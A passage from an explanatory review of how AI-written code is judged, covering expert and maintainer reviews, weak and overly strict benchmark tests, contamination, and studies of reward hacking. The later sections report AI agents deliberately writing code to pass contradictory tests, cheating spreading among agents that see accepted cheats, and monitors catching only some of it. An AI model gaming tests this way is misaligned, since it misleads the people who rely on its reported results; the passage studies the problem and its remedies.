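Two people choosing uniformly at random among the six ratings would differ by 1.94 on average. By that rough standard, the experts agreed about commenting hardly more than they would have by chance. For two versions of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, one expert strongly preferred the version with many comments (5), while the other two preferred the version with few (1 and 1). A reward model trained on a single expert's choice would learn to reward either many comments or few, depending on which expert made it.

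Mokhova and colleagues measured how far each language model's rating was from the average of the experts' ratings. They chose not to report how often the models agreed with the experts, because that would require a right answer for each pair. Of the five models they compared, Qwen3-Coder-30B came closest, with an average distance of 1.25, compared with 1.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.85 for GPT-5 mini.

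The first two figures aren't comparable with the experts' own 1.74, even though they look better, because the two measures differ. The Fibonacci ratings of 5, 1 and 1 average 2.33. A model that answered 2, a rating no expert gave, would be only 0.33 from that average, while a model that answered 1 would be 1.33 away despite matching two of the three experts. Measuring distance from the average therefore favours models that give middling answers when the experts are split.

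GPT-5 mini used the six ratings in roughly the same proportions as the experts, while most of the other models chose the ends of the scale far more often. But its ratings of individual pairs were the second furthest from the experts' ratings. Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 disagreements about complexity and found that GPT-5 mini sometimes chose the less efficient program because the code looked simpler. In other cases it assumed a typical input where an expert had considered the worst one.

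The models' own preferences were also inconsistent, which is a flaw in a model meant to stand in for a programmer's taste. In another test, 13 models first chose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that fitted the descriptions. The two choices matched only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini and 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90% of the time, but it never kept its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

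### Maintainers' reviews of patches that pass

In working software, the judgement that matters is often whether a project's maintainers, the developers who look after it, accept a change to its code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared maintainers' judgements with test results in two studies.

METR (2025) gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent is a system that can use tools and take many steps by itself. On average, its patches (proposed code changes) passed the project developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 patches, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

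Only four of these 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke rules on formatting or types, and two had other quality problems. One passed even though it didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, about a third of the time the original developers took to complete a whole task.

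Four patches are very few, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. The second study improved on both points. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 real issues, and a patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests. (These tests have faults of their own. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular change can be too strict for other valid solutions.)

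The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and were not told which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A raw rate of 34%, for example, would become an adjusted rate of 50%.

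After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the passing patches. Without it, the models' acceptance rates were a third to a half of their pass rates on the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because a sample of 47 patches is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

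Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the issue. How often each reason applied varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

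The study also gives some direct evidence that people reject programs that fail tests. The maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. So in this sample, the tests predicted maintainers' decisions well when a patch failed but poorly when it passed.

The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the results as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

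### Turning a maintainer's standards into checks

Asking maintainers to review every patch is slow, and they may not judge the same patch in the same way twice. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to write their standards down in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark for which maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing both the task and the criteria for a good solution. The criteria take several forms:

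| What a maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change works | Run tests on the new code |
| The rest of the project still works and follows its style rules | Run the project's own build and style checks |
| The model has written useful tests | Run those tests on the old code, where they should fail |
| The change touches only what it needs to | Limit the files and the number of lines that may change |
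| The code is readable and fits the project | Have a language model review it against a written criterion |

Fixed tests can reject a good solution because it uses a different function name, so for some tasks a language model first adapts the tests to the solution. The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, which means that failing any one would stop a merge. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

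A blocker can fail one program and pass another that behaves the same way. In one task, the model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the lines would end up in different places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero, although ordinary tests of the output would have passed it.

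Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method but draws on more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing every copy of a bug when the task mentions only one. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

These scores are predictions of what maintainers would decide, since maintainers do not look at each solution. The predictions depend on how well the maintainers foresaw the possible solutions and how well a language model applies their criteria. The scores also differ from the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, because a solution can clear every blocker and still lose points for style. The share of solutions that clear every blocker must therefore be at least as high as the score.

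Some models changed order under the stricter criteria. In Cognition's table, SWE-2 scored 50.0% on the previous version, ahead of Grok 4.7 with 47.6%. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and Grok 4.7 scored 28.6%. The tasks also changed, so the stricter criteria may not be the only reason.

### The case for trusting the tests

One argument for tests is that the human judgements in these studies are unreliable. Maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had merged, and experts often disagreed about working programs. Tests usually give the same program the same result every time.

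More votes can reduce this kind of noise. If each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the better program and they vote independently, a majority of 101 voters will choose it about 98% of the time. But more votes don't help when voters share a bias. If each has a 60% chance of choosing the worse program because it looks nicer, a majority of 101 will choose the worse program about 98% of the time.

Coding votes show some evidence of such a bias. LMArena publishes ratings with and without an adjustment for answer style, such as length and formatting. In the coding ratings that Zhong and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 69 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the adjustment and 11 points behind after it. Presentation can be useful to a programmer, so not all of this shift is an error, but it is large enough to make raw votes a doubtful guide to which model writes better code.

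People who run a program can also miss faults that a test would catch, because they may not try the right input. Suppose a voter asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list and tries the programs on 1, 2 and 3. Program B gives the right answer, and the voter may prefer it to program C because it is shorter and faster. A test with only negative numbers would show that B is wrong.

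Experienced developers miss faults too. Every version of the Fibonacci function that the three experts rated crashes if the input is 0, although nobody had asked the experts to look for bugs. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition ran an automated audit and found a security flaw in code from one of the projects. Cognition's reference solution differs from the project's original change in 80% of the tasks, and careful checking often found rare cases that the original change had handled badly.

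These points support using tests to decide whether a program works, but they don't resolve the maintainers' complaints about patches that passed. Some of those complaints were that the code failed to fix the issue. Better tests could catch many of these failures, and FrontierCode shows that automatic checks can also detect problems such as unnecessary changes and useless tests. Commenting is harder to check automatically. A program can count comments, but someone has to decide how many there should be, and the experts gave no consistent answer.

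## Audits of the tests and of how models pass them

Tests give a program the same mark every time, even when that mark is wrong. Program B, which wrongly starts from 0, passes whenever every test list contains a positive number. Tests can also fail a program that works. Suppose a hidden test required 0 for an empty list, although the task specified that every list would have at least one number. Programs A and C would crash on that test and fail, while B would pass.

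### HumanEval with 80 times more tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much weak tests inflated HumanEval scores. Their tool, EvalPlus, prompted ChatGPT with each reference solution to generate difficult inputs. It then made many variants of these inputs with small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs and used written conditions for each function to screen out invalid inputs, such as an empty list where the task doesn't allow one.

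"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" tests 26 models on HumanEval, which it reports has an average of 9.6 tests per problem, and on HumanEval+, an extended version with an average of 764. Pass@k was up to 19.3% to 28.9% lower on HumanEval+, depending on k. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval+ but not on HumanEval. The paper also found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were faulty.

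The number of tests matters less than the choice of inputs. Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ down to about 16 tests per problem, and the smaller set caught wrong programs almost as well as the full one. A large number of carelessly chosen tests can still miss B, which fails only when every number in the list is negative. If each test list held ten numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, only one list in 1,024 would be entirely negative, and B would pass 764 tests about 47% of the time. A single list deliberately made up of negative numbers would catch it.

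### False passes and wrongly rejected programs in larger benchmarks

The projects' own developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but didn't design them to separate every correct fix from every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in two steps. First, GPT-5 wrote tests for code connected with each fix that the existing tests never reached. Then it wrote plausible but wrong fixes that still passed, and more tests to catch them.

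The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, a fix had to convert a password to text before using it. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, much as B passes when no list is entirely negative.

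New tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that required incidental details of the reference fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Without the 53 tasks, 1,683 patches are still rejected.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference can still be correct. *PatchDiff*, the method used in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), compares the behavior of a patch and the reference on newly generated inputs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that *PatchDiff* flagged 260 of 877 passing patches. Inspection of 77 flagged patches found 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Wu, Feng and colleagues also ran all the projects' developer-written tests, including those the benchmark leaves out, and 68 of the 877 patches failed.

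False passes also get into training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 patches from attempts that developers had used to fine-tune a coding agent because the final patches passed their tests. On a case that the issue described, 169 of the patches gave a different result from the reference. A language model judged 60 patches (6.9%) to be wrong. A second model's review would have put the figure at 10.1%, and no person checked the labels.

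These audits and two others mentioned by Rajan give a wide range of rates:

| Programs that had passed | How the auditors checked them | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11,041 patches by leading agents on SWE-bench Verified | Stronger tests | 19.8% |
| 877 patches by three systems on SWE-bench Verified | All of the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| 873 attempts in one training set | Comparison with the reference, then review by a language model | 6.9% |
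| 485 attempts in a second training set | The same | 5.4% |
| 4,487 attempts on five benchmarks (the TestJack audit) | New tests that the reference passes | 34.4% |
| 1,344 patches on DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written tasks | Review by a language model | 0.9% |

The rates measure different things, because the programs and the standards of proof differ. TestJack counts any failure on a new test that the reference solution passes, so it may count some valid alternative solutions as wrong. Comparing programs with the reference and then reviewing the results is more cautious, but it can miss faults on untested inputs.

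Datacurve, the company that makes DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model judge the patches. The tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, VentureBeat reported. On DeepSWE the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve had an interest in this result, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also found serious faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Experienced engineers judged 249 of its 731 tasks to be broken. They named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, so most of the broken tasks had some other main fault, such as tests that were too strict or prompts that left out requirements.

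### What wrong labels do to a reward model's score

How far false passes distort a reward model's benchmark score depends on how common they are. Suppose every pair contains one passing and one failing program, and a share f of the passing programs in these pairs is wrong. Suppose also that every failing program really is wrong, and that a perfect judge of correctness always puts a correct program above a wrong one but orders two wrong programs at random. The judge agrees with the label on all the pairs with a correct program and on half of the others, so its pairwise accuracy is

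$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{2} = 1 - \frac{f}{2}$$

If [1, 2, 3] were the only test, A, B and C would pass and D would fail. One of the three passing programs is wrong, so the perfect judge would average 5/6. With f = 0.2, close to the share that Yu and colleagues found, its accuracy would be 0.90. With f = 0.069 it would be about 0.97. (The first rate comes from agents' patches to large projects, and f may be quite different for the short functions in most reward-model benchmarks.)

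The weakest assumption is that the judge orders two wrong programs at random. B gives the right answer for most lists and D never gives one, so a judge that also considered how nearly right a program was would prefer B. If the judge puts the false pass first in a share s of the pairs in which both programs are wrong, its accuracy becomes

$$1 - f + f s$$

which reaches 1 when s is 1. The figure of 1 − f/2 is therefore a ceiling only for a judge that has no reason to prefer the false pass.

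A reward model can also raise s by learning which errors the tests miss, as a policy does when it earns full reward for B. Take f = 0.2 and a reward model that gets 95% of the correctly labelled pairs right and ranks the false pass higher in 90% of the rest. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.94, which beats the perfect judge's 0.90 even though the reward model is worse at recognising correct code. Stronger tests that caught the false passes would remove the misleading pairs, and the perfect judge would then score 1 and the reward model 0.95.

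Wrongly rejected programs lower the ceiling further. If a share g of the failing programs is in fact correct, the errors in the two programs are independent, and the judge also orders two correct programs at random, its accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{f+g}{2}$$

The shares f and g depend on how many programs are correct to begin with. The table applies Datacurve's two rates for SWE-Bench Pro, on the reading that the tests accept 8.5% of wrong programs and reject 24% of correct ones at every level of difficulty:

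| Share of programs that are correct | Wrong programs among the passes (f) | Correct programs among the fails (g) | Accuracy of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 3% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 10% | 21% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 1% | 70% | 0.64 |

Most programs written for hard problems are wrong, so even a fairly low rate of accepting wrong programs makes half the passes false. Most of the fails on easy problems are correct programs that the tests wrongly reject. Benchmarks that keep only problems of medium difficulty, such as the one by Frick and colleagues, avoid both extremes.

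Benchmarks with planted bugs are less affected by this problem because whoever inserted the bug knows which program is worse. This helps explain the very high scores on HumanEvalPack.

### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

Contamination means that a model's training data included the benchmark's problems or their solutions. Wu and colleagues stress that this is a separate fault from weak tests. A newly written problem can have weak tests, and strong tests can correctly pass a program that a model reproduced from memory. Such a pass is misleading as evidence that the model can solve new problems. In a reward-model benchmark, familiarity with a published solution could likewise help a model choose it without judging whether it works.

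SWE-bench Verified had both contamination and faulty tests, although it was meant to be a clean selection of tasks, each reviewed by three experts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. But in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

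OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name failed.

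OpenAI picked tasks that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the roughly 82 flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the 500, more than the earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, in up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. This shows that their training data included some of the material, but the test did not measure how much it raised their scores.

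Contamination and overly strict tests make each other worse. If the tests require a name that the problem never gives, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that only solves the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark instead of better programming.

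OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July after estimating in an audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### How often models pass tests without solving the task

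B is an honest mistake. A model can also write a program just to pass the tests, whether or not it does what the task requires. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents visible tests of separate features and holds back tests that combine them. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did less well on the hidden ones, and the gap between the two scores was larger for smaller models. This gap can include honest mistakes, since B would also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore counts only confirmed cheats, as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests.

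Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed the ambiguity by changing tests to contradict the task description and telling models to follow the description when the two conflicted. A program that follows the description can't pass, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. With one expected answer changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench. These rates come from tasks where honest work was bound to fail, so they don't show how often models cheat on ordinary tasks.

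The newest evidence on agents that work in teams comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents were given contest problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one wrong test. The instructions forbade cheating and let agents report the fault. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which in most conditions showed whether each one was accepted or rejected.

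| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it (nearly always rejecting it) | 34% |

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 single agents with an empty record cheated. In a team setting without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents did. Describing how the code would be marked was enough to weaken an explicit rule for these agents.

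The effect carried over to new problems within a conversation. When the second problem came with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if the first record had shown an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if the first record had also been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

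Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. An accepted cheat also raised the rate of cheating in the other OpenAI models and in two open models. It did not have this effect on Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The results therefore show how strongly an accepted cheat can influence some models, but they don't establish a general rate of cheating for teams of agents.

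The harm from training a policy on false passes is less clear. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on MBPP in which training with leaky tests changed the score on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. Similarly, counting near misses as passes in CodeScaler's training did little harm on average. But both results come mainly from short programs and contest problems, and the harm could be greater with an agent that learns to look for faults in the grading.

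### How much the remedies help

Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating on the altered SWE-bench tasks, but it also lowered scores on the original ones, since agents could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the scores and prevented some of the cheating. Changes to the instructions had effects that varied by model. The cells give cheating rates before and after each change, on tasks with contradictory tests:

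| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% | over 85% to 33% | – |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% to 54% | – | 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% | much smaller effect |

All of these models date from 2025, so the sizes of the effects may have changed. Hiding the tests also doesn't prevent incorrect code from passing when the model isn't trying to cheat. SWE-bench's standard procedure already hides its tests, and B would pass a list of positive numbers whether the list was hidden or visible.

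More tests catch more honest mistakes, as EvalPlus and *SWE-ABS* found, but automatic test writing is unreliable. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test sets failed the reference solution. Running each new test on the reference removes these, and with that check the method produced working tests against 290 of 324 wrong fixes. But a test can pass this check and still reject other correct solutions. Yu and colleagues had to correct overly specific tests in 53 tasks, and all of those tests came from a process that used the reference as its standard.

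*SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs generated tests on pools of correct and incorrect patches for the same issue to see whether the tests can tell them apart. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration reproduced the original bug and its fix on 59.29% of tasks, but accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.21%. The second standard is demanding because one misjudged patch fails the whole task. The benchmark also leaves out issues for which every configuration easily wrote a test. Its labels come from the source benchmarks' own tests, so some "correct" patches may be false passes.

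New problems address contamination, and writing them carefully can also improve the tests. DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never added them to the public projects, according to Epoch AI. Its handwritten checks test what a program does, without requiring a particular implementation. Datacurve's error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% suggest that this works, and Rajan's separate review found only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed. Once the tasks are public, though, later models may train on them.

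The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had a model search for wrong patches that would pass the tests, and it found some for 23 of 100 sampled tasks, compared with 9 of 112 on DeepSWE. These are the shares of tasks that could accept a wrong patch, and they are much higher than the share of ordinary passing patches that are wrong.

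Reviewing code that passes can catch what the tests miss, and maintainers' reviews also find faults that no test was meant to detect. Automatic reviewers cost less, but their accuracy varies. The reviewer in one of Vaid's experiments approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The monitors that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tried caught 86–89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. When agents share their work, the timing of a review also matters. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents that saw the cheat still copied it. Vaid recommends that systems run hidden tests before labelling any submission as accepted.
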